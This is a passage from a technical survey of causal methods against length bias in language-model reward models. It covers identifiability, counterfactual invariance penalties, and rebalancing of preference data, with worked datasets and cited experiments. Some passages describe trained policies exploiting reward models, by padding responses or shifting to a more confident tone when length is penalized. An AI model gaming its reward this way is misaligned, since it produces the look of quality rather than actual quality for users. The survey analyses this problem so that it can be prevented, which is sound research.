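$$\sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$$

If $\beta_a = 0$, the artifact has no arrow to the label. If $\beta_a = 1$, it has one. Now suppose that $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated, so that $A = bS + a$ for some constants $a$ and $b > 0$. Then

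$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - b)S + A + (\alpha - a)$$

The artifact doesn't appear on the left and has a weight of 1 on the right. Both sides give every pair the same probability, so they have the same loss, and more data of this kind won't favor either.

For example, let $S$ be the first response's lead in quality and $A$ its lead in length, in hundreds of words. Suppose every 2 points of quality come with 100 extra words. The three models $\sigma(S)$, $\sigma(0.5S + A)$ and $\sigma(2A)$ then make the same prediction for every pair in the data. When the first response is 2 points better and 100 words longer, each model gives it a 0.88 chance of winning. But if two responses are identical except for 100 words of padding in the first, the models give the padded response a chance of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 respectively. The training data contain no such pair, but a policy trained against the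 reward can easily produce padded responses.

The proof conflicts with the paper's assumption of faithfulness. Under perfect correlation, $S$ determines $A$, so once $S$ is known, $A$ adds no information about the label, even if the arrow exists. The graph doesn't imply this independence, so faithfulness rules it out. The proof also treats the artifact as a function of both the prompt and the responses, which contradicts the artifact's definition but doesn't affect the algebra.

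The conclusion still holds far beyond the cases the proof covers. Nobody observes the contextual signal $S$, and the graph requires only that it be some function of the prompt and the two responses. Suppose the label depends on $S + 0.5A$, where $A$ is the difference in word count. We can define $S' = S + 0.5A$, which is also a function of the prompt and the responses, and draw the graph with no arrow from $A$ to the label. This graph fits the labels exactly as well, however weak the correlation between $S$ and $A$. To rule out $S'$, we need a standard from outside the labels for what counts as serving the prompt.

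### Two datasets that look the same

The problem also appears in simple counts from two hypothetical datasets. Each has 1,000 preference pairs, and in every pair one response is longer than the other.

In dataset 1, the longer response has better content in 600 pairs, and labelers always choose the response with better content. In dataset 2, the longer response has better content in 500 pairs. Labelers choose it in all of those and wrongly choose it in 100 of the other 500.

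| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response better, and chosen | 600 | 500 |
| Shorter response better, but longer one chosen | 0 | 100 |
| Shorter response better, and chosen | 400 | 400 |
| **Total with longer response chosen** | **600** | **600** |

In dataset 1, length does not influence the label. It predicts the label only because it is associated with content, as Srivastava and colleagues' graph allows. In dataset 2, length is unrelated to content and predicts the label because labelers are biased toward longer responses. Wang and colleagues' graph represents this bias as an arrow from length to the label.

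A preference dataset records the two responses and which one was preferred, but not which one was better, so we see only the total in the last row and not the rows above it. A model that uses only length reaches the same minimum loss, 0.67, on both datasets. Mixtures are also possible, such as 550 pairs in which the longer response is better and 50 mistakes. Liu and colleagues found a total of roughly 60% in their real training data, which alone is not evidence of labeler bias.

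All 100 incorrect labels in dataset 2 favor the longer response, so a reward model that gives length some weight will fit the labels better than one that scores content perfectly. Training to minimize the loss therefore favors using length over learning only from the 900 correct labels and treating the errors as noise.

Checking the content independently would distinguish the datasets. If we drew 60 random pairs in which the longer response won, we would expect no mistakes in dataset 1 and about ten in dataset 2. This works only if the checkers are less influenced by length than the original labelers. Experienced reviewers gave higher ratings to padded peer reviews, so asking more people for their opinion may reproduce the error. Math answers are easier to check because they can be compared with a known solution.

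### What the graphs leave out

None of the five graphs has a variable for who labeled a pair, where the prompt came from, which model wrote each response or what instructions the labeler had. Srivastava and colleagues come closest by assuming that correlations with spurious attributes may change with the labeler or the response generator.

The omissions matter because preference datasets are often mixtures. Liu and colleagues combined eight sources. In three of them (SHP, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), which supplied more than half of the data, the chosen responses were longer on average than the rejected ones. UltraFeedback is the largest, and its labels come from a language model rather than people. A single arrow from length to "the label" therefore averages over different labelers with possibly different biases. A reward model trained on the mixture may learn that average and apply it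 to prompts from every source.

If a dataset compares a strong, wordy model with a weak, terse one, the graph should include the path length ← model → content → label. Conditioning on the model would block this path, but only if the dataset records which model wrote each response. Each model's responses must also vary in length, since we can't separate length from authorship if one model always writes more.

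Rating instructions can reverse the effect of length. HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has one subset labeled for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous question might win when rated for helpfulness and lose when rated for harmlessness. If the causal graph has no variable for the instructions, the two labels for the same pair of responses appear to contradict each other.

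### What it takes to learn causes from labels

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask what must be true for recorded preferences to answer causal questions. They treat labeling like a medical trial, with the prompt and two responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome. $L(x; y, y')$ is the choice a person would make if shown prompt $x$ with responses $y$ and $y'$. Each person has such a choice for every possible pair, but we observe it only for the pairs they saw.

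They start with three assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice the person would make on that pair.
- Unconfoundedness: the pairs people see are unrelated to how they would choose, so $L(x; y, y') \perp (X, Y, Y')$.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x; y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']$$

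The left side is how people in general would choose if we showed them this pair, and the right side is how the people who saw it chose. Without the assumptions, the two can differ.

Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts, because any dataset lacks almost every possible response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means that some list of features, such as the type of task, correctness and style, captures everything that affects the reward. Latent positivity means that every combination of those features can occur. We can then predict the label on a new pair from old pairs with the same features. Length can be one of the features, so we can estimate its effect on preferences instead of assuming it is zero.

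The perfect correlation in Liu and colleagues' proof violates latent positivity, because no pair has a difference in quality without a difference in length. Real correlations are weaker, but they can still make the effects hard to separate with limited data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that complete responses usually need elaboration, so few responses are both complete and succinct.

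One experiment tested the effect of correlated features using UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction following. It used artificial labels generated from a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training data. The reward models were then tested on new pairs with either the same correlation or a negative one.

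| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Ordinary test accuracy barely changed as the correlation rose, so it was a poor indicator of the failure. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third column is a realistic case. However, the models trained without any correlation also lost about 5 points on the negatively correlated pairs. Those pairs may be harder, because a response that does well on one rating tends to do badly on the other. Only the rest of the gap, about 5 more points at a correlation of 0.9, comes from the training correlation. The same reasoning applies to any two features that usually occur together, although the experiment didn't involve length.

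Unconfoundedness fails when people write their own prompts and then judge the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and are more likely than other users to want that level of detail. Expertise therefore influences both the response pair and the label. Expertise alone can't make the longer response win, because the same person judges both responses. The problem arises when the model applies what it has learned to other users. It may learn that detailed answers are preferred for niche medical questions, which is true of experts, and then give the same long answer to a worried patient who asks one.

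Their main experiment on confounding used HH-RLHF, with synthetic labels added so that each pair had one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They varied how often the labeler's objective matched the kind of prompt. In the original dataset it always matches, because labelers judge assistance requests for helpfulness and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers for harmlessness. They tested a plain reward model and two designed to separate the objective from the text. When trained on data with this perfect match, all three scored just under 55% on the mismatched combinations, barely better than guessing. All three improved when the training data included some mismatched examples, and the two specialized designs then did better than the plain one.

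So a causally motivated architecture helps only if the data contain some of the missing combinations. The experiment also made the task easier by giving the models the objective behind each label. Real datasets seldom record what a user was trying to achieve, which leaves the confounder unobserved. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Data from several settings might identify the causes under weaker conditions, but they leave that case for future work.

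### Experiments that could settle an arrow

We can test the arrow from length to label by changing only the length. The experimenter takes existing pairs, randomly selects which responses to pad or trim without changing their content, and asks labelers which response in each pair they prefer. Randomization removes the usual correlations between length and other factors, including the writer's care, the generating model and the user's expertise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call controlled, randomized experiments the gold standard and recommend deliberately intervening on features over passively collecting more preferences.

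Padding the shorter response in every pair until it becomes the longer one would distinguish dataset 1 from dataset 2. The two datasets have identical totals before the padding. In dataset 1, labelers follow content, so they would still choose the originally shorter response 400 times. In dataset 2, they would choose it in all 500 pairs where it is better and in a fifth of the others, for a total of 600. These predictions assume that padding doesn't change the content and that labelers don't find padded text more annoying than a naturally long response.

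The quantity to report is what Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the average marginal component effect. For length, this is the probability that labelers prefer a long response to a short one that matches it in every other feature, averaged over a mix of prompts and responses that the researcher chooses. A value of 0.5 means length has no average effect. The choice of mix can hide effects of length. If labelers like padding in essays and dislike it in factual answers, the average over a mix of both could be close to 0.5 even though length affects the label in each case.

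Goldberg and colleagues' experiment with padded peer reviews comes close to this design and shows that the arrow from length to judgment exists for those readers. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with longer explanations also suggests that length affects judgment, but neither study asked people to choose between two responses. Lu and colleagues used a language model to lengthen and shorten responses while keeping their factual content. That is the right kind of edit for this purpose, but they showed the results to reward models rather than to people.

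Liu and colleagues suggest a different intervention, replacing the prompt with an unrelated one while keeping the two responses. Any preference that remains after the swap must come from something other than how well the responses serve the prompt. The test covers formatting and stock phrases as well as length, and it doesn't require anyone to edit text. With human labelers, however, it would probably exaggerate the effect of artifacts. Labelers choosing between two irrelevant responses have little to go on except appearance, which they might ignore if one response answered the question. The swap also can't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for safe responses.

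Experiments on labelers can show only what influences labelers, not whether length has a causal effect on the true reward. Srivastava and colleagues assume it has none and leave that arrow out of their graph. Testing this assumption requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on labelers' impressions, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a student can solve the next problem after reading the explanation.

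## Counterfactual invariance and the independences it implies

To make a reward model ignore length, we could edit the length of many responses and train the model to give each edited version the same score as the original. But cutting a response from 100 words to 50 without losing content is hard and sometimes impossible. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes using a property that any predictor unaffected by length must have and that we can check in ordinary, unedited data. Which property this is depends on the causal graph.

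### The same response at two lengths

Let $T$ be a prompt together with a response, and let $Z$ be the feature that shouldn't matter. Write $T(z)$ for the text we would have seen if someone had set the feature to $z$ and left everything else alone. A reward $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(T(z)) = f(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

with exceptions allowed only on a set of texts that has probability zero. The definition concerns individual responses. Equal average scores for long and short responses don't satisfy it, because each answer must keep its own score when it grows from 100 words to 300.

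Veitch and colleagues divide the text according to what the feature affects. In one of their examples, a model predicts from a product review whether readers will vote it helpful, and the feature is the review's sentiment. Some of the text, called $T_0$, would be the same whatever the sentiment. The rest changes with sentiment, and some of that also influences the votes. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, and readers might find the details helpful.

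A predictor is invariant exactly when it depends on $T_0$ alone. Veitch and colleagues prove that $T_0$ exists whenever the feature takes discrete values, as length does once we sort responses into bins. We don't need to list what $T_0$ contains, which would be infeasible for something as complicated as text.

The contents of $T_0$ depend on how the length changes. If someone pads a finished response, the content belongs to $T_0$ and an invariant reward can use it. If the writer works to a word limit, much of the content falls outside $T_0$. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that when all the variables are discrete, the invariant functions in almost every causal model use only variables that $Z$ doesn't affect, even indirectly. If the word limit affects everything the writer says, the only invariant reward gives all responses the same score. A sensible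 length-invariance requirement therefore has to refer to edits that leave the content unchanged.

### Reading the independence off the graph

An invariant reward depends only on $T_0$, so it is independent of the feature whenever $T_0$ is. We can use d-separation to find when $T_0$ is independent of the feature. Let $L$ be the label.

Readers vote on a review after reading it, so the text causes the label. Sentiment and votes may also share a cause. Book reviews might be more positive than other reviews, for example, and book buyers might click "helpful" more often. This gives the path $T_0 \to L \leftarrow \text{product type} \to Z$. The label is a collider on this path, which is therefore blocked unless we condition on the label. The same is true of the path that runs from $Z$ to the label through the rest of the text. An invariant predictor then satisfies

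$$f(T) \perp Z$$

Wang and colleagues' graph includes a direct arrow from length to the label. The result is the same with this arrow, because the label is also a collider on $T_0 \to L \leftarrow Z$.

A film critic who decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it reverses the direction, so that the label causes the text. Suppose the feature is the film's genre, and fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. The path is now $T_0 \leftarrow L \leftarrow \text{fan base} \to Z$. It has no collider, so $T_0$ and genre are associated. Conditioning on the rating blocks the path, and an invariant predictor satisfies

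$$f(T) \perp Z \mid L$$

Selection can also link the feature to the label. Suppose again that the text causes the label, but an example enters the dataset only if it meets a condition that depends on both the label and the feature. The path is $T_0 \to L \to \text{inclusion} \leftarrow Z$. Inclusion is a collider, and using only included examples conditions on it, which opens the path. Conditioning on the label blocks the path, which again gives $f(T) \perp Z \mid L$. This also requires that the feature and the label share no cause, and that the rest of the text provides no more information about the label once we know $T_0$ and $Z$. Otherwise, conditioning on the label would open other paths.

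| How the data arise | What an invariant reward satisfies | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label, no selection | $f(T) \perp Z$ | Marginal |
| Label causes text | $f(T) \perp Z \mid L$ | Conditional |
| Text causes label, selection on label and feature | $f(T) \perp Z \mid L$ | Conditional |

A marginal penalty is a training term that grows with the difference between the reward distributions of long and short responses. A conditional penalty uses the same difference, but measured separately within each value of the label, which for preference data means within chosen and within rejected responses. Veitch and colleagues measure the difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between distributions, but other measures would work.

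In fairness research, where $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex, the marginal independence is known as demographic parity, the conditional one as equalized odds, and counterfactual invariance as counterfactual fairness. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) offers all three as separate constraints for training reward models. They are not interchangeable, because demographic parity and equalized odds usually can't both hold, and the causal graph determines which of them counterfactual fairness implies.

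Veitch and colleagues tested whether the penalty needs to match the causal structure by training text classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018. In one test, they attached a meaningless suffix to common words such as "the" in Amazon reviews, made the suffix predictive of the star rating, and then swapped it to see whether predictions changed. The rating causes the text here, so the conditional penalty is the right one. The lowest share of changed predictions was 1.4% with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty, which also worked well only when accuracy fell sharply. In another test, the classifier predicted whether a product was clothing, and the spurious feature was sentiment, which they changed by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty was again the wrong one, and it made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps than ordinary training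 did.

The marginal penalty worked on data where the text causes the label. When the correlation between sentiment and helpful votes reversed, an ordinary classifier that predicted votes did worse than chance, while classifiers with a low marginal discrepancy lost less accuracy. These are small classifiers that read one text at a time, so the results are stronger evidence for the theory than for how a reward model will behave.

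### A reward that passes the test and still uses length

The independences are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose half of all prompts ask for an essay and half for a quick fact, and each prompt has one long and one short response whose content is unrelated to their length. A reward model scores the content correctly but adds a point to the long response on essay prompts and to the short response on quick-fact prompts.

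Half of the long responses and half of the short ones get the extra point, so the reward is independent of length and the marginal penalty is zero. If labelers choose purely on content, the conditional penalty is also zero. Yet switching any response between long and short changes its reward by a point, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to pad its essays and trim its factual answers.

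The example adapts one by Fawkes and Evans, who also ask how far from invariance such a function can be. If half of the long responses and half of the short ones get a high reward, the share of responses whose reward would stay the same if their length changed could be anything from 0% to 100%. They prove that, in general, no set of independences puts a lower bound on this share. They also prove that the invariant models have measure zero among discrete causal models that satisfy the independences, which roughly means that a model drawn at random would never be invariant. This second result is less worrying than it sounds, because exact equalities nearly always have measure zero, and a reward that changed very slightly with length would do little harm.

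The lack of a bound is a real problem, and the essay example is fairly realistic, since a reward model could learn that pattern from labelers who like length on some prompts and dislike it on others. But training doesn't draw models at random, and the matching penalties did make Veitch and colleagues' classifiers less sensitive to edits.

Papers on reward models sometimes conflate counterfactual invariance with the independence it implies. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two, calling the independence "merely a necessary condition". Yang and colleagues cite Veitch and colleagues for what they call causal invariance, but they give the formula for marginal independence and explain it as insensitivity to non-causal attributes. The reward in the essay example satisfies that formula, yet it is as sensitive to length as a reward can be.

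### Which graph fits a comparison

A labeler normally reads two responses and then chooses one, so the text causes the label. Wang and colleagues draw their graph this way and derive only the marginal independence from it. They also test a version that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, for the practical reason that developers mostly care about generating responses like the chosen ones. Their graph doesn't support this version, because the label is a collider between content and length, so an invariant reward will generally depend statistically on length among the chosen responses.

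Some preference data fit a different causal graph because the label exists before the text, as when a developer asks a language model for one good response and one deliberately flawed one. Veitch and colleagues studied a similar case in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs whose annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. A negation such as "not" in the second sentence often appeared with the label "contradiction". The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the groups of examples where this association didn't hold, while the marginal penalty didn't help.

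Selection is also common, because curators discard pairs. They might keep only the pairs on which several labelers agree. If labelers agree more often when the longer response is better, then whether a pair is included depends on both length and label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that preference data is often "collected opportunistically" from user-written prompts and machine-written responses, so a large dataset may well combine several of these processes.

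Comparisons also raise problems that Veitch and colleagues' graphs don't cover. Whether a response is chosen depends on the other response too, since a mediocre answer beats a bad one and loses to a good one. Conditioning on "chosen" therefore brings in information about the other response.

The second problem is that rewards for different prompts don't share a scale. If a reward model happens to score all responses to essay prompts 5 points higher than responses to factual ones, the reward correlates strongly with length across the dataset, because essays are longer. A marginal penalty would then penalize this correlation, even though it doesn't come from preferring long answers.

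In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to make a chatbot answer equally well whatever race or gender the user mentions. Matching the average rewards for two versions of a prompt is unreliable, because the reward model may score everything higher under one version. They therefore also score the responses to both versions under the same prompt, after swapping the demographic words in the responses. The equivalent for length is to compare longer and shorter responses to the same prompt.

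### Which penalty fits which dataset

Datasets 1 and 2, the hypothetical sets of 1,000 preference pairs from the previous section, allow this comparison because every pair has one longer and one shorter response. In dataset 1, the longer response is better in 600 pairs, and labelers always choose the better response. In dataset 2, the longer response is better in 500 pairs, and labelers choose it in all of those and in 100 pairs where the shorter one is better.

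Let the correct reward be 1 for the response with better content and 0 for the other. This reward depends only on content, so padding never changes it, and a good penalty should not penalize it. We can check whether the penalties meet this requirement by simple counting. Since the reward is always 0 or 1, two groups with the same average reward also have the same distribution of rewards.

| Average of the correct reward | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 1 with 10% label errors |
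|---|---|---|---|
| All longer responses | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All shorter responses | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Chosen, longer | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Chosen, shorter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Rejected, longer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Rejected, shorter | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| **Penalty that leaves it alone** | **Conditional** | **Marginal** | **Neither** |

In dataset 1, the marginal penalty works against the correct reward, because longer responses are better more often. A reward that gives 1 to exactly one response per pair can satisfy this penalty only if the longer response wins 500 times, so it must misrank at least 100 pairs. The model could also equalize the averages by subtracting 0.2 from the reward of every longer response. Padding would then lower a response's reward by 0.2, so the penalty would have turned an invariant reward into one that is biased against length.

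Veitch and colleagues' graphs assume that $T_0$, the part of the text that the feature doesn't affect, is also statistically independent of the feature. They acknowledge that if a common cause links the two, as when a writer's care affects both content and length, their method discards more information than it should.

In dataset 2, the correct reward incurs the conditional penalty but not the marginal one. Of the 600 longer responses that labelers chose, 100 have worse content, so the correct reward averages 500/600 = 0.83 among them. All 400 of the shorter chosen responses have better content and score 1. The conditional penalty penalizes the reward for this gap, although the gap comes from bias in the labels.

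The conditional penalty also fails to penalize the reward we want to avoid, one that reproduces every label in dataset 2, including the 100 mistakes. This reward gives every chosen response a 1 and every rejected response a 0, whatever its length, so the conditional penalty is zero. The ordinary training loss also favors this reward because it fits the labels perfectly. The marginal penalty is above zero, because the longer responses average 0.6 and the shorter ones 0.4.

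A developer can't tell from the labels which of the two datasets they have, so they have to choose between the penalties using a causal graph from another source.

### Label errors, and conditioning on something other than the label

The conditional penalty works in dataset 1 only because the labels always match which response has better content, so conditioning on the label amounts to conditioning on content.

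Suppose labelers choose the wrong response in a random 10% of pairs, regardless of length. They choose the longer response in 540 of the 600 pairs where it is better and, by mistake, in 40 of the other 400. The correct reward therefore averages 540/580 = 0.93 among the longer chosen responses and 360/420 = 0.86 among the shorter ones. With 25% errors, the two averages are 0.82 and 0.67. If the labels were pure noise, they would be 0.60 and 0.40, the same as in the marginal comparison.

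The conditional penalty can still work when labels contain errors. Suppose labelers again make 10% random errors, this time on 1,000 pairs in which length and content are unrelated, so the longer and shorter responses each win 500 times. A curator then discards a third of the pairs in which the shorter response won, leaving 333, so the longer response wins 60% of the remaining pairs. The correct reward averages 0.90 among chosen responses of either length and 0.10 among rejected ones. The conditional penalty works here because the curator selected on the labels, as in Veitch and colleagues' selection graph. In the noisy version of dataset 1, however, length is associated with content, and a noisy label can't fully account for that association.

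Conditioning on a different variable may help. Fawkes and Evans show that an invariant reward is independent of the feature given any valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables sufficient to estimate the feature's causal effect on the reward. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, comparing long and short responses within each group would avoid penalizing a reward for correctness. This requires a record of which person or model wrote each response.

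If the content determines the length, as when adding a missing step makes a proof longer, the adjustment set has to include the content. The developer then needs a separate measure of content, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) extends this reasoning to data from several sources. It proves that no single independence holds for every kind of link between a feature and a label. If the sources also differ in content, only independences that condition on the source remain valid.

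An experiment with photographs of toys illustrates this. The lighting correlates with the type of toy, and the sources contain different toys. The correct penalty conditions on both label and source, and it gave 85.4% accuracy on a new source. Conditioning on the label alone gave 79.7%, on the source alone 76.2%, and on nothing 72.7%. With a wrong penalty, accuracy was also sensitive to the penalty's weight and fell below 40% as the weight increased. Ordinary training reached 65.5%, so even the wrong penalties helped when their weights were well tuned. But the tuning used validation data that resembled the new source, which a developer may not have.

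Data from several sources can sometimes reveal the right graph. Kaur and colleagues give tests that distinguish selection from a common cause and from a direct effect of the label on the feature, provided that the sources don't differ in content. Preference mixtures probably don't meet that condition, since a dataset of technical questions differs from one of casual dialogue in much more than length. Kaur and colleagues conclude that in such cases someone who knows how the data arose has to specify the type of link.

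## Resampling and reweighting preference pairs

The simplest way to stop a reward model from learning that longer responses win is to balance its training data by discarding or reweighting preference pairs until the longer response wins exactly half the time. Balancing requires only the response lengths and the labels, and the rest of the training stays the same.

### Balancing step by step

The subsampling version works as follows:

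1. Measure the length gap in each pair and note whether the longer response won.
2. Group pairs with similar gaps, such as 1–10 tokens, 11–20 tokens and so on, and split these groups by type of prompt.
3. In each group, count the pairs that the longer response won and the pairs that the shorter one won.
4. Discard pairs at random from the larger set until the two counts match.
5. Train the reward model on the remaining pairs.

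Without grouping, pairs that are balanced overall can still be imbalanced within groups. Suppose the longer response wins 200 of 500 pairs with a small length gap and 300 of 500 with a large one. It wins half of all pairs, but a model can still learn to prefer responses that are much longer. Similarly, a preference for long essays can cancel out a preference for short factual answers. However, if one prompt type is "asks for a single sentence", balancing within it removes the evidence that longer responses should lose there.

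The reweighting version keeps every pair and multiplies its loss by

$$w = \frac{P(\text{length order})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{length order},\ \text{label})}$$

Each pair's weight is a fraction. The numerator is how often its combination of length and label would occur if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how often that combination does occur. Suppose the longer response wins 600 of 1,000 pairs, and the two responses in each pair appear in random order. The first response is longer half the time and wins half the time, and it is both longer and chosen in 30% of pairs. A pair that the longer response won therefore gets a weight of 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, and a pair that the shorter one won gets 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. After weighting, longer and shorter responses each have a total of 500 wins.

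Subsampling would leave 800 of these pairs. Reweighting would give an effective sample size of 960 by the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, so it wastes less data. For a 900 to 100 split, subsampling leaves 200 pairs and reweighting has an effective sample size of 360.

### Balancing the two hypothetical datasets

In both hypothetical datasets from the earlier sections, the longer response wins 600 of 1,000 pairs. In dataset 1 it wins because it is better, while in dataset 2 it wins 100 of those pairs only because labelers are biased toward length. Subsampling keeps a random 400 of those 600 pairs in each dataset.

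| | Dataset 1, before → after | Dataset 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response better, and chosen | 600 → 400 | 500 → 333 |
| Shorter response better, but longer one chosen | 0 → 0 | 100 → 67 |
| Shorter response better, and chosen | 400 → 400 | 400 → 400 |
| Wrong labels where the shorter response is better | 0% → 0% | 20% → 14% |
| Pairs in which the longer response is better | 60% → 50% | 50% → 42% |

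In dataset 1, balancing discards 200 correct labels and adds no errors. Length is now unrelated to both the label and the content.

In dataset 2, a random draw keeps about two thirds of the 100 wrong labels and two thirds of the 500 correct ones, because it selects pairs without regard to whether their labels are correct. Of the 467 remaining pairs in which the shorter response is better, 67 (14%) still have the wrong label. Reweighting gives the same proportion. Balancing has removed the overall association between length and label, but not the labelers' bias. All 67 errors favor the longer response, so the reward model can still reduce its training loss by using length.

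Balancing also creates an association between length and content in dataset 2. The longer response is now better in only 42% of pairs, but it is preferred in half of all pairs because of the remaining bias.

### How balancing can overcorrect

The good result in dataset 1 depends on perfect labels. Suppose labelers choose the wrong response in a random 10% of pairs. The longer response then wins 580 pairs, and balancing keeps 420 of them.

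Before balancing, the odds that the better response wins are 9 to 1, whether it is longer or shorter. After balancing, they are 6.5 to 1 if it is longer and 12.4 to 1 if it is shorter. To fit the balanced data, a Bradley-Terry model has to subtract 0.32 points from the longer response's score, even though the labelers had no bias about length.

This happens because balancing multiplies the odds of the longer response winning by the same factor in every pair, regardless of why it was winning. The factor is the number of pairs the shorter response won divided by the number the longer one won, here 420/580. The adjustment cancels some of the labelers' bias if that bias caused the imbalance, but it introduces a bias against length if the imbalance came from content and the labels are noisy. This may be one way for curated data to produce the bias against verbose answers that Fein and colleagues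 found in newer reward models.

Balancing only part of the way would reduce this risk. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a temperature $\tau$ to set how far the balancing goes. If $f^+$ is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, and $f^-$ is the share in which it is shorter, they sample the first kind with frequency

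$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}}$$

A high temperature brings the split close to even. With a 60/40 split, a temperature of 1 gives 55/45, 0.5 leaves it almost unchanged, and 0.1 worsens the imbalance to 88/12. The right setting depends on how much of the imbalance comes from content, which can't be determined from the labels. Zhang and colleagues combine this sampling with a length penalty, and use the resulting reward models to choose training pairs for DPO.

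### Groups that can't be balanced

Balancing requires overlap, meaning that every group must include some pairs in which the longer response wins and some in which the shorter one wins. If the longer response wins every pair in a group, subsampling discards the whole group, and reweighting fails because the group has no pairs with the opposite outcome to upweight.

Groups that barely meet this condition are also a problem. Suppose the longer response wins 58 of 60 pairs. Subsampling leaves four pairs. Reweighting gives the two pairs won by the shorter response a weight of 15 each, so together they count as much as the other 58. If one of those two labels is a mistake, the model learns mostly noise from this group.

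Developers can merge groups or cap the weights, but both leave some imbalance. They can also drop a group, but then the model gets no training on pairs of that kind. Or they can create the missing pairs, as Kim and colleagues do by generating responses that differ in content but have similar lengths.

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, tested reweighting on a task with a much stronger shortcut. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They undersampled healthy women so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. Since 30% of all X-rays showed pneumonia, the weight formula gives each healthy woman a weight of 7.

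They then tested the classifiers on data with the same association and on data in which sex and pneumonia were unrelated. The table reports the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so 0.50 is chance.

| Training method | Same association | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
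| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Weighting alone helped, although the ordinary classifier's results varied widely over the five runs. Adding the marginal penalty gave the best result when the association was absent. Makar and colleagues explain that reweighting alone would remove the shortcut with unlimited data but gives unstable estimates with limited data, and that the penalty reduces this instability. Without weights, the penalty works against a correct classifier, because pneumonia and sex are associated in the unweighted data.

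The combination would suit dataset 1. Without balancing, the marginal penalty works against the correct reward there. After balancing, the correct reward averages 0.5 for both longer and shorter responses, so the penalty doesn't distort it. In dataset 2, the marginal penalty was already right, and balancing makes it wrong. The correct reward then averages 0.42 for longer responses and 0.58 for shorter ones, and the penalty would push these averages together. The method assumes that the label and the shortcut are correlated but that neither influences the other. A labeler who favors long responses violates this assumption.

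### Balancing several features at once

Each additional feature multiplies the number of groups. Ten ranges of length gap and five types of prompt make 50 groups. Suppose we also want to balance bullet points, bold type, headings, confident tone and agreement with the user. The longer response can have more, less or the same amount of each, which makes 50 × 3⁵ = 12,150 groups. WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, has about 19,600 pairs, an average of fewer than two per group. A group is usable only if it has at least one pair where the longer response won and one where the shorter response won, so balancing would discard most of the data.

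Balancing each feature separately saves data but can leave combinations unbalanced. For example, length and bullet points might each have no correlation with which response wins, while long responses with many bullets still win most of the time.

Resampling and reweighting don't correct for spurious features that nobody has listed. Suppose the more flattering response wins 70% of pairs, whether the winner is longer or shorter. Balancing the pairs by length leaves that figure at 70%. The reward model can no longer use length, so it may rely more on flattery. Similarly, when Lamparth and colleagues penalized a policy for length, it became more confident in tone.

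### Experiments with balanced preference data

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues balanced three preference datasets by the length difference between chosen and rejected responses, using 10-token bins. For example, if pairs whose chosen response was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose chosen response was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the excess. They then measured the correlation between reward and length across eight responses to the same prompt. Each cell of the table gives the result for the ordinary reward model first, then the balanced one.

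| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | – | 257 → 148 | 94 → 82 |
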